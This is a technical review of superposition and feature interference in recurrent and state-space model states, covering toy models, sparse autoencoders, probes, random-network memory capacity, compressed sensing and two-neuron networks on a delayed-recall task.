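# Superposition and feature mixing in the hidden states of recurrent and state-space models

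## What superposition means and what a recurrent state holds

Superposition in a neural network means representing more features than there are dimensions. The network turns its input into vectors of numbers, called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent and that a researcher can name and test for, such as a text being in French or a bracket still being open. A vector of 768 numbers can represent 768 features without any of them interfering with the others. Language probably has many more properties worth tracking, and a network can represent more of them if they share dimensions, but then they mix to some extent.

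Most of the evidence for superposition comes from transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Recurrent networks and state-space models carry a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, from each token (a word or a piece of a word) to the next. This state has to hold all the information from earlier text that the model will use later, so it should run out of room quickly. There is much less evidence on whether features in the state overlap and whether they can be separated again.

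### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture that most later work uses. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the current strength fᵢ of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The simplest way to recover a feature's strength, fᵢ, is to take the dot product of h with the feature's direction. This returns exactly fᵢ if all directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. But a space of m dimensions holds at most m such directions. With more than m features, some directions must overlap, and the dot product for a feature then also includes part of the strength of the features it overlaps with, an error called interference.

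*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates superposition with just three features in two dimensions. The three feature directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Each feature is read with a dot product followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Active features (strength 1) | Dot products | After the ReLU |
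|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. With two active, each is read out at half its strength. This error comes from the readout, because the vector still determines the correct values if at least one of the three features is known to be off. Multiplying the dot products by two thirds and then subtracting the smallest result from each gives 1, 1, 0. With all three active at equal strength, the directions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

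The arrangement works if features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the three features is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others. Then 57% of the inputs with at least one active feature have two or three, and the ReLU readout gets those inputs wrong. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the share falls to 5%. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition that there must be far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

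Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements on its own. Their toy model compresses n feature values x into m numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs them as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a learned offset. Each value is zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more important features weighted more heavily. With five features and two dimensions, the model trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

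The same model without the ReLU never does this. Its loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the model represents more features, the second rises with every overlap, and in the linear case an extra overlapping feature never pays for itself. The ReLU changes the balance because negative interference costs nothing when a single feature is active, and a negative offset can push small positive interference below zero as well. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) adds a useful distinction within this toy model. What matters is how many features the trained model represents, not how many exist in the data: up to m they can stay at right angles, beyond m they must overlap, and the model may still leave some out.

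### Mixed neurons, overlapping directions, merged features

A neuron, here one coordinate of an activation vector, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Polysemanticity is a weak sign of superposition, though people often treat it as evidence. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of directions rather than neurons. They also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons formed in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

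Features with overlapping directions, as in the 120-degree example, do interfere in any coordinate system, but a suitable decoder can still recover them most of the time.

Features are harder to separate when they have exactly the same direction. If w₁ and w₂ are both equal to w, the activation is h = (f₁ + f₂)w, and a linear readout along any vector v returns (f₁ + f₂)(v·w). Changing v only rescales the sum. A nonlinear decoder does no better unless the features' possible values help identify them, for instance if one feature always has strength 1 when present and the other always has strength 2. This merging is hard to undo in a recurrent model because later outputs depend on the past only through the model's present states. Once two features have merged in every layer's state, the model permanently loses the distinction, though a researcher who logged the earlier states might still be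 able to tell them apart.

### The evidence from transformers

Studies of superposition in transformers usually examine the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders, a method explained below, to the middle layer's residual stream in Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had a dictionary of about 34 million directions. Fewer than 300 of these were active on an average token, which fits the sparse regime required in the toy model. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Turning individual directions up or down changed the model's output in ways that fitted their interpretation.

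This is good evidence that a residual stream contains many sparse, usable directions, but weaker evidence of how many, because the researchers chose the size of the dictionary and about 65% of the directions in the largest one never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Scaling results give some indirect support for superposition. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that a model's loss under strong superposition should fall in proportion to 1 divided by its width, which implies an exponent of 1, and fitted an exponent of 0.91 in openly available language models. But their check on feature geometry covered only the final layer, which turns activations into word predictions. Superposition in transformers is therefore a well-supported hypothesis, but nobody seems to have confirmed it by counting features directly.

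### What a recurrent model carries forward

A plain recurrent network keeps a vector hₜ and recomputes it at every token xₜ:

hₜ = tanh(A hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

A and U are learned matrices, the same at every step, and the tanh function squashes each coordinate to between −1 and 1. Without the tanh and the offset b, the recurrence unrolls into a plain sum:

hₜ = U xₜ + A U xₜ₋₁ + A²U xₜ₋₂ + …

An input's direction thus changes with its age, the number of steps since it entered the state. A state that must hold inputs of several ages at once needs room for every combination of feature and age, and the resulting overlap is called temporal superposition.

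State-space layers drop the nonlinearity from the recurrence. In Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, a layer has many channels, and each channel keeps a short vector of its own:

hₜ = aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ xₜ Bₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

Here xₜ is a single number, the channel's input, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The entries of aₜ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old state is kept. The term Δₜ xₜ Bₜ is the write, the update that one token adds to the state. The dot product with Cₜ is the read, which extracts an output from the state. The layer computes Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from each token, which is why people call Mamba a selective state-space model. Mamba-130M, a small released version, has 1,536 channels per layer with 16 numbers each, so each layer's state has 24,576 numbers.

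Other layers keep a matrix S and write to it with outer products. From each token the layer computes a key kₜ, a value vₜ and a query qₜ:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜqₜ

The state is then S = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, and a read returns Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). If the query equals a stored key of length 1 that is orthogonal to all the others, the read returns that key's value exactly. Otherwise, the result also includes other values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the query, which is again interference, here between key-value pairs. Practical designs add a decay, and some use the delta rule, which corrects the value already stored under a key instead of adding to it.

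Mamba nearly fits this form too. All channels of a layer share the same Bₜ and Cₜ, so apart from the decay, the layer's whole state is a 1,536 by 16 matrix with Bₜ as the key and Cₜ as the query. At most 16 keys can be mutually orthogonal.

Mamba also has a residual stream, which is separate from all of these states. In Mamba-130M it has 768 numbers per token position. The model computes it anew at every token instead of carrying it forward, so a direction found there is at best indirect evidence about the recurrent state.

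A transformer carries forward a key-value cache that grows with each token. Each layer stores the key and value of every earlier token as separate entries, so different tokens don't have to share numbers. At a width of 768, with ordinary attention, each layer stores 1,536 numbers per token. After 16 tokens, one layer's cache is as large as the state of a Mamba-130M layer, and after 1,000 tokens it is about 62 times as large.

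Features can also be less sparse in a fixed-size recurrent state than in a residual stream. Suppose a feature is active on 5% of tokens, independently of its earlier appearances. A state that retains the last 20 tokens will contain at least one occurrence of that feature 64% of the time. Occurrences from different positions either share a direction and add together, or use separate directions, so that each feature needs several.

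### Probes, patches and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations. For example, a probe on a recurrent state might be trained to identify the token from five steps back. Success on fresh data shows that the information is present in linearly readable form, but not that the model uses it, since even randomly initialised networks make many functions of their input linearly readable. A poor probe score does not prove that a feature is absent. Suppose two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and each is active 5% of the time with strength 1. By the formulas of Shi and colleagues, a ReLU decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains only 50%, however rare the features become.

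Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher saves an activation from a run on one input, substitutes it for the corresponding activation in a run on a second input, and measures how the output changes. In a recurrent model, the natural target is the state at one time step. The researcher swaps that state, lets the model continue, and checks whether later outputs reflect the input that produced the new state. Patching along a single direction is more likely to mislead than swapping a whole state. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which the patching direction combined a component that tracked a concept but had no effect on the output with another that could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching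 along this direction changed the answer through a route that the model had not been using. A test can also miss a feature that the model does use, because removing it may change nothing if a second pathway carries the same information.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of properties in advance. It is a network that researchers train to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions, its atoms, from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the reconstruction of an activation x is

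x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

and training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The vectors dᵢ are the atoms, which are learned along with eᵢ, cᵢ and b. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity so that most of the fᵢ end up at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activities smaller and the atoms longer.

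Dictionary learning has many known weaknesses as of 2026. The penalty shrinks activities below their proper values, which later designs partly correct. A wider dictionary can split one feature over several atoms, and different training runs can produce different atoms. In absorption, a specific atom takes over part of a more general feature. The word "short" always begins with S, so a single atom that covers both the word and its first letter incurs less penalty than two separate atoms, and the atom for "begins with S" is inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Some features also don't fit a single direction. Days of the week, for example, can lie on a circle.

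Some popular scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hardly depend on whether the SAE has learned anything. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), reported by Shi and colleagues, a language model tried to predict from a short description when each atom would fire. A dictionary with its atoms frozen at random values scored 0.87, and a fully trained one scored 0.90. Editing a model through an SAE is also complicated, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction discards everything the SAE failed to rebuild. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding that error back, so that the measured effect comes from the edit alone.

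### What would count as evidence in a recurrent state

The most direct evidence of superposition would be a count of how many features from a fixed list a given decoder can recover from the state within a set error tolerance. For overlapping features, Shi and colleagues call the number recovered per dimension the packing degree, which cannot exceed 1 if the features are orthogonal. They found no report of it for any trained network. In a recurrent state, the list may include the same feature from several earlier time steps, and the packing degree depends on which dimensions are counted. One channel of Mamba-130M has 16 state dimensions and a whole layer has 24,576, so a hundred successful probes on a layer's state are not evidence of superposition. However, a model's states may occupy only a small part of the available space, in which case features start to overlap well before they outnumber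 the nominal dimensions.

The choice of decoder matters here because state-space and matrix layers read their states linearly. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) that the width must grow almost with the square of k for one linear map to recover every combination of k active features. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width that grows only roughly in proportion to k. In a recurrent state, every feature that has not yet decayed counts towards k.

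Besides the number of features, it helps to know how much their directions overlap. If the directions are the columns of W, the matrix WᵀW contains all their dot products. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how the off-diagonal entries grow as a toy model packs in more features. Among d unit vectors in m dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product with an absolute value of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). This lower bound is 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. For 32 directions in 16 dimensions, the bound is 0.18.

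The feature directions in a trained network have to be estimated, and the estimates can be misleading. A probe's weights don't give the feature's direction, because training tilts them away from anything that would interfere. Overlapping SAE atoms don't prove that the features themselves overlap, because absorption can produce such atoms from orthogonal features.

The remaining requirement is that changing one feature in the state should change later outputs in the way the feature's meaning predicts. If the features are in superposition, the same edit should usually also change the readings of features that overlap with the edited one, with larger changes for larger overlaps. The readings of features at right angles to it should not change. Shi and colleagues searched the literature for work on superposition at scale in a selective state-space language model and found none.

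## Random recurrent networks that store a sequence as a sum

Mixing in a recurrent state is easiest to study in networks with random weights, which mix their inputs by design and are simple enough to analyze exactly. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) derives how accurately such a network can recall a sequence of symbols. All the results concern the recurrent state, since these networks have no residual stream. In the simplest case, the network has no tanh or offset, and its recurrent matrix A and input matrix U are fixed in advance instead of learned.

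Each input selects one symbol from an alphabet of D symbols, and U gives each symbol s a code u(s), a vector of N random numbers. A is an orthogonal matrix, so it preserves lengths and angles. One simple choice is a permutation, which just moves each number to another position. If the state starts at zero and the network reads M symbols, the recurrence unrolls into a sum of M terms:

h = u(s₀) + A u(s₁) + A² u(s₂) + …

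Here s₀ is the newest symbol and sᵢ is the symbol of age i. Because a symbol's code changes with its age, the sum preserves the order of the sequence.

The scheme comes from vector symbolic architectures, a family of models that represent symbols as long random vectors. These models combine vectors by addition and by binding, which turns two vectors into a third that resembles neither. In the recurrent network, multiplying by Aⁱ binds a symbol to its age. Other kinds of binding let the same sum hold other structures. Frady and colleagues stored the frequencies of letter triples in *Alice in Wonderland* this way, and the readout errors again matched their theory.

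A feature in this setting is a particular symbol with a particular age. With 27 symbols (the letters and a space) and 50 positions, there are 1,350 features, of which 50 are active. A network with 1,000 neurons therefore has to hold them in superposition.

### Signal and crosstalk

To find out which symbol arrived i steps ago, the readout undoes i applications of A and compares the result with every code:

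score(s) = u(s) · A⁻ⁱh / N

Suppose every entry of every code is +1 or −1 at random. The dot product of a code with itself is then N, so the correct symbol gets a score of 1 from its own term in the sum. The other M − 1 stored items also affect the score. Each contributes the dot product of two unrelated random codes, which is a sum of N random signs with mean 0 and variance N. Dividing by N leaves a variance of 1/N per item. If the contributions are independent, their variances add up to (M − 1)/N. An incorrect symbol gets no signal and crosstalk from all M items, with variance M/N. For long sequences the difference between M − 1 and M hardly matters, and the ratio of the signal to the standard deviation of the crosstalk is

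r = √(N/M)

The readout picks the symbol with the highest score. For large N the scores are close to normally distributed, which gives the probability of a correct answer:

P = ∫ φ(z) Φ(z + r)ᴰ⁻¹ dz

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. The variable z is the crosstalk in the correct symbol's score, measured in standard deviations. Φ(z + r) is the chance that one particular incorrect symbol scores lower, and all D − 1 of them must do so. This formula matched simulations for several vector symbolic architectures, including ones with normally distributed or complex-valued codes. Setting many code entries to zero made no difference either, because it weakens signal and crosstalk equally. Noise in the neurons does matter: if each step adds noise with the same variance as the code entries, the effect on r is the same as doubling the number of stored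 items.

For N = 1,000 and D = 27, the formula gives the following values. The last column shows how much the answers reveal about the sequence after discounting lucky guesses.

| Stored symbols | Signal-to-crosstalk ratio | Accuracy per symbol | Information recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.47 | 98.6% | 229 bits |
| 100 | 3.16 | 85% | 347 bits |
| 200 | 2.24 | 59% | 373 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 19% | 247 bits |

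There is no sharp limit on how many symbols the network can store. It recalls nearly all of a 50-symbol sequence and about 119 symbols of a 200-symbol sequence, while guessing would be right 3.7% of the time.

The individual scores are much less accurate than the symbols chosen from them. With 50 stored symbols, the crosstalk in a score has a variance of 0.05. The score estimates whether a given symbol occurred at a given age, a value that is 0 or 1 and has a variance of only about 0.036. A linear probe based on this dot product would therefore explain roughly 40% of the variance in that value, even though choosing the highest of the 27 scores gives the right symbol 98.6% of the time. Choosing the highest score works because exactly one symbol must be present at each age, a constraint that the probe doesn't use.

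### How much the state can hold

Frady and colleagues calculate a maximum capacity of nearly 0.4 bits per neuron for a 27-symbol alphabet, about four times what an earlier approximation by Plate suggested. Earlier analyses assumed nearly perfect recall, but capacity peaks where many individual answers are wrong. With larger alphabets, the maximum rises to a little over 0.5 bits per neuron. A network that stores a single code from an enormous alphabet can reach 1 bit per neuron because there is no crosstalk. In a network of 100 neurons, adding a second item reduced the maximum to about 0.5 bits per neuron.

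High accuracy requires more neurons per stored symbol, but the number needed grows slowly with the size of the alphabet. By the paper's tighter approximation for low error rates, an error rate of 1% requires about 23 neurons per stored symbol for an alphabet of 27 symbols and about 48 for an alphabet of 27,000. A state of 1,000 numbers can thus hold about 20 symbols from the larger alphabet. That gives 540,000 possible combinations of symbol and age, or 540 per dimension, but only 20 are active at once. Because crosstalk depends on how many features are active, the number of possible features is a poor measure of how crowded a state is.

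### Forgetting

In the network described so far, the oldest symbol is as easy to recall as the newest. But every new input adds crosstalk, and in an endless stream nothing would stay readable. One remedy is to multiply A by a number λ slightly below 1. An item of age i then has strength λⁱ, and the crosstalk levels off, so that

r(i) = λⁱ √(N(1 − λ²))

With N = 1,000 and λ = 0.99, the crosstalk is as strong as that of about 50 undecayed items. The network recalls the newest symbol, one of 27 possible, with about 98.5% accuracy. Accuracy falls to 59% at age 69, when the signal has halved, and to 19% at age 149.

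A network also forgets when its neurons saturate. Suppose the codes consist of +1s and −1s and each neuron's value must stay between −κ and κ. Once a neuron reaches a limit, further input in the same direction doesn't change it, so part of the record is lost. Frady and colleagues found that this resembles exponential decay with a time constant (the time in which the signal falls to 37%) of about ⅔κ² steps. Setting κ to 12 gives about 100 steps, nearly the same as λ = 0.99. When time constants were matched, clipped neurons, tanh neurons and decaying weights produced similar but not identical accuracy curves. We therefore can't tell from a recency effect in a trained network which mechanism causes it.

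A network that gradually forgets can store at most about 0.3 bits per neuron from an endless stream of symbols, compared with about 0.5 for a finite sequence that starts from an empty state. The capacity is lower because items too faint to read still add crosstalk. For capacity to grow in proportion to the number of neurons, N, the time constant of forgetting must also grow in proportion to N. If it stays fixed, capacity grows only with the logarithm of N.

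### Learned codes

Random codes overlap by chance, and Frady and colleagues tested whether training could find better ones in a network of 500 linear neurons. They kept A fixed and used gradient descent to train the codes in U and the readout together to name the symbol from a set number of steps back. For a large alphabet, the trained network performed exactly as the formula predicts for an untrained network with random codes. For a small alphabet, it did better than the formula predicts, but no better than a network that kept its random codes and fitted only the readout by linear regression. The first version of the work, *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017), reported the same lack of improvement over the theory with 1,000 neurons. Training for too long lowered accuracy for heavily loaded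 states.

The regression readout helps because it accounts for the overlaps between codes. It multiplies the state by the inverse of its covariance matrix before taking dot products, which amplifies directions in which the state varies little. This removes much of the crosstalk when M × D, the number of values in the input sequence, is at most about N. Above that, the regression readout is hardly better than plain dot products.

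This is good evidence that random codes are hard to beat on this task, but the task had little structure for training to exploit. The symbols were independent and equally likely, and A was fixed at a matrix that causes no forgetting. A network that also learns A, or that can drop inputs it won't need, might still learn a better geometry.

### The linear limit

The threshold near N reflects Herbert Jaeger's 2001 proof that the total linear memory of a recurrent network cannot exceed its number of neurons. *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (White, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2004) gives a short derivation that also covers noise. The paper's network receives one number xₜ at each step, through a fixed vector u. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated over time. For each age i, the best linear readout estimates xₜ₋ᵢ from the current state, and m(i) is the share of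 that input's variance that the estimate explains.

Without noise, an input of age i lies along pᵢ = Aⁱu, and the covariance of the state is C = Σ pᵢpᵢᵀ. The best readout weights are C⁻¹pᵢ, which gives m(i) = pᵢᵀC⁻¹pᵢ. Summing over all ages gives

Σ m(i) = trace(C⁻¹ Σ pᵢpᵢᵀ) = trace(C⁻¹C) = N

provided C has an inverse. Noise lowers the total. A network can recall N inputs perfectly, or 2N inputs with half the variance explained for each, but no choice of weights raises the sum.

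White and colleagues compared two ways of using this budget. A shift register stores each of the last N inputs in its own orthogonal direction and discards older ones, so there is no crosstalk. A random orthogonal network with decay lets inputs from different times overlap. With noise, its capacity peaks at an intermediate decay rate, because old inputs interfere with recent ones if decay is weaker and signals fade into the noise too early if it is stronger. In both designs, the number of inputs the network can recall reasonably well can grow in proportion to N, although the random network needs noise that shrinks as N grows. In simulations with generic, non-orthogonal random weights, this number did not seem to grow in proportion to N.

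The derivation uses only the variance and correlations of the inputs, so it also applies to sparse inputs if the readout is linear. For Gaussian inputs and noise, even a nonlinear decoder cannot do better, because the best estimate is linear. Exceeding N requires inputs with more structure than Gaussian noise and a nonlinear decoder that exploits that structure, such as one that picks the highest score.

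### Sparse sequences and compressed sensing

Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2010), in *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, proposed a more general decoder for inputs that are zero at most steps. If the input history has T values and the state has N numbers, with T larger than N, the state supplies too few equations to determine the history. Infinitely many histories fit. But if the true one has only k nonzero values, and the codes of any 2k ages are linearly independent, no other history with k or fewer nonzero values produces the same state. Searching directly for the history with the fewest nonzero values quickly becomes infeasible. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, replaces this search with an easier problem:

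minimise Σ |xᵢ| subject to h = Σ xᵢ Aⁱu

where xᵢ is now the input of age i. Under suitable conditions on the codes, the solution is the sparse history that was actually stored.

Ganguli and Sompolinsky's theory replaces the codes Aⁱu with independent random vectors of decaying length, which ignores the correlations that arise because one matrix generates all the codes. In an example with decay, where 1% of inputs were nonzero, the decoder made errors, but its reconstruction stayed well correlated with the true input for inputs up to about 4N steps old. Orthogonal recurrent networks showed this advantage, while generic recurrent networks and feedforward ones such as the shift register did not. A shift register deletes every input after N steps, so the decoder cannot recover older inputs.

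Charles, Yap and Rozell (2013), in *Short Term Memory Capacity in Networks via the Restricted Isometry Property*, removed the approximation and proved a guarantee for the actual dynamics. They require that the network roughly preserves distances between sparse histories, so that two different histories can't end up at nearly the same state. For a finite sequence and a suitable orthogonal network without decay, this holds with probability of at least 1 − η if

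N ≥ C k μ² log⁴(T) log(1/η) / δ²

Here δ is the permitted distortion of squared distances and C is an unspecified constant. The inputs can be nonzero at most steps, provided they are sparse in some known basis, for instance as a sum of a few wavelets, which are short wave-shaped pulses of different lengths and positions. The factor μ measures how similar that basis is to a set of pure tones, which matters because this network's state amounts to the Fourier transform of the input history at N/2 random frequencies. A random sample of frequencies captures a single pulse, which contributes to all of them, but may miss a pure tone, which contributes mainly near one. In simulations, sequences built from a few cosines were much harder to recover.

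In the main example, a network of 100 neurons received 480 input values built from 24 wavelets, without noise. The decoder recovered all 480 values exactly from the final state. The guarantee probably doesn't cover this case, since log⁴(480) alone is about 1,450, far more than the number of neurons. The theorem describes how the required number of neurons grows, but the evidence that decoding works at this size comes from simulation.

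"Memory beyond the number of neurons" here means that the sequence is longer than the number of neurons, N, counting steps that carry little or no information. The network still had about four neurons for each active wavelet. The sequence length can grow very quickly with N if the number of active elements stays fixed. If a fixed fraction of steps is active, the length grows at best in proportion to N, though the constant of proportionality may be large.

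For endless streams, Charles and colleagues again need decay, and they must also choose a window of past steps to decode. Inputs older than the window act as noise, but a longer window leaves more unknowns to estimate from the same N numbers. In a simulation with 500 neurons, λ = 0.999 and 400 nonzero values among 8,000, a window of about 4,000 steps gave the lowest error. Frady and colleagues reach a simpler scaling for sparse sequences, N = r²Mp, where p is the fraction of steps with an input. They acknowledge that this is too optimistic for very long sequences, because the powers of A eventually repeat and the codes stop being independent. Their readout has the practical advantage that it can retrieve a single item without reconstructing the whole history.

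### Known codes and learned codes

All of these decoders use codes that are known in advance. In the random network, u(s) and A determine the direction of every symbol at every age. The compressed-sensing decoder also requires the basis in which the inputs are sparse. Researchers who study a trained language model have its weights, but they don't know in advance which features the model writes into its state. In selective models, the way a stored feature changes with age also depends on the tokens that follow it.

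A sparse autoencoder has to learn these directions from examples of states. This may be feasible, since Charles and colleagues cite earlier work in which algorithms learned a sparse basis from data, in one case from compressed measurements alone. But their own guarantee assumes the basis is known, so it doesn't show whether a sparse autoencoder will find the right directions.

The random network shows roughly how much harder the SAE's task is. With 27 symbols and 50 ages, a standard SAE would need 1,350 atoms, one for each combination, although 27 codes and a single matrix generate all of them. Its encoder also decides on each atom separately, without checking whether the active atoms together reconstruct the state. Suppose the SAE has learned the exact codes for the 1,000-neuron network and uses them as its encoder weights. With a score threshold of 0.5, it would detect about 49 of the 50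 stored symbols, along with about 16 that are not there. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would leave about one false detection, but the SAE would miss four or five of the stored symbols.

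## Small trained networks on a delayed recall task

The random networks in the previous section had a fixed recurrent matrix, so training could not change how an input moves through the state over time. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) also trained this matrix in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*. Most of their networks have two hidden neurons, so every direction in the state can be drawn in two dimensions. The networks have no residual stream, and all the results concern the recurrent state.

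### The k-delay task

At each step the network receives a number xₜ and has to output the number it received k steps earlier. During the first k steps the correct output is zero. With k = 0 the network only has to reproduce its current input, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Each input is nonzero with probability p, independently of the others, and the nonzero values are usually distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Sparsity, 1 − p, is the expected fraction of time steps with zero input, so at 99% sparsity about one step in a hundred has a nonzero input.

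The simplest version of the network is linear:

hₜ = Wₕ hₜ₋₁ + Wₓ xₜ

yₜ = v · hₜ

Wₕ and Wₓ take the places of A and U in the earlier formulas, and v is the readout. As before, the state is a sum of past inputs, with an input of age s along the direction

wₛ = Wₕˢ Wₓ

At any moment, inputs of k + 1 ages matter. The network must recall the input of age k now and the younger ones later, while older inputs can only cause errors. A network with k + 1 neurons could give each age its own orthogonal direction, like the shift register described earlier. With fewer neurons the directions must overlap, which Sharma and colleagues named temporal superposition. They call the familiar kind, in which different features share dimensions at the same moment, spatial superposition. A network that has to recall d features after k steps is subject to both kinds, because it has to represent d(k + 1) combinations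 of feature and age.

### Two kinds of interference

Projection interference occurs when an input of the wrong age has a nonzero dot product with the readout, so it shows up in the output too early or too late. Composition interference occurs when several inputs add up to a state that looks like a different input.

Both appear in a small example with two neurons and a delay of k = 3. At each step, Wₕ rotates the state by 90 degrees and shrinks it to 0.7 of its length. The readout points along w₃ and is scaled so that an input of strength 1 gives an output of 1 at age 3. A ReLU then removes negative outputs.

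| Age of the input | Angle to the readout | Dot product | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 180° | −2.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 180° | −0.49 | 0 |
| 6 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0° | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Without the ReLU, projection interference would make the output at age 1 twice as large as the correct answer and give it the wrong sign. With the ReLU, the network reproduces a lone input exactly at age 3, with echoes of 24% at age 7 and 6% at age 11. The squared echoes add up to about 6% of the error of a network that always outputs zero. Two neurons can thus track four ages quite well if only one input is present.

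If a second input of strength 1 arrives two steps after the first, it has age 1 when the first reaches age 3, and the dot product is 1 − 2.04 = −1.04. The ReLU turns this into zero, so the first input is lost. The state is then identical to that produced by a single input of age 1 and strength 0.51. This is composition interference. Since strengths can take any value between 0 and 1, no decoder could distinguish the two histories using the state alone. Two steps later, the network returns 0.51 for the second input instead of 1.

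### What the loss rewards

For the linear network, Sharma and colleagues derive the expected squared error exactly. Write gₛ for the dot product v · wₛ, μ for the mean of the nonzero input values and ν for their mean square. After the first k steps, the expected error at each step is

pν(gₖ − 1)² − 2p²μ² Σₛ≠ₖ gₛ + pν Σₛ≠ₖ gₛ² + p²μ² Σₛ≠ᵣ gₛgᵣ

The first term falls as gₖ approaches 1, so it rewards returning the right input at full strength. The second term, the mean correction, rewards positive dot products at the wrong ages. The inputs are positive on average and this network has no output offset, so some spillover brings the average output closer to the average target. The mean correction disappears if the network has an offset or the inputs average zero.

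The third term, projection interference, penalises every nonzero dot product at a wrong age, whatever its sign. The last term, composition interference, penalises pairs of ages whose dot products have the same sign and rewards pairs with opposite signs, because those tend to cancel.

An appendix to the paper rearranges the four terms into two parts:

(pν − p²μ²) [(gₖ − 1)² + Σₛ≠ₖ gₛ²] + p²μ² (Σₛ gₛ − 1)²

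The factor in front of the bracket is the variance of the inputs, and the bracket measures how far the readout is from selecting age k alone. The second part is zero if the dot products sum to 1, which makes the average output correct. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second part has three times the weight of the first when every step carries an input, and less than 1% of the first's weight at 99% sparsity.

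### The linear network: a spiral and gradual forgetting

Sharma and colleagues trained a linear two-neuron network with a delay of 3 at 90% sparsity, and the formula closely predicted the measured loss throughout training. The loss fell in stages. The directions first all lined up with the readout, then fanned out in order of age and settled into a spiral into the origin. By step 17,500 the eigenvalues of Wₕ were 0.68 ± 0.37i, which means a turn of about 29 degrees and a shrinkage factor of 0.77 per step.

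This network doesn't recall very well. With those eigenvalues, the best linear readout returns about 0.30 of the target input from three steps back, along with 0.29 of the input from two steps back and 0.23 of the input from four. The readout explains about 30% of the target's variance. A linear readout of the 90-degree spiral from the example would explain at most 25%, at any rate of shrinkage.

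Better training would not remove the blur. François, Orvieto and Bach (2025) proved in *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* that when linear networks have to look K steps back with a state of only S numbers, even the best ones must average over a window around the target whose width is proportional to K/S. Sparser inputs don't help either, since the linear memory limit from the previous section still applies.

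This network forgets gradually. Sharma and colleagues show that the average loss stays finite on ever longer sequences only if the spectral radius of Wₕ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The only exceptions require weights that cancel exactly. An input therefore fades by a roughly constant factor at every turn of the spiral and is still faintly present long after it is needed for the task.

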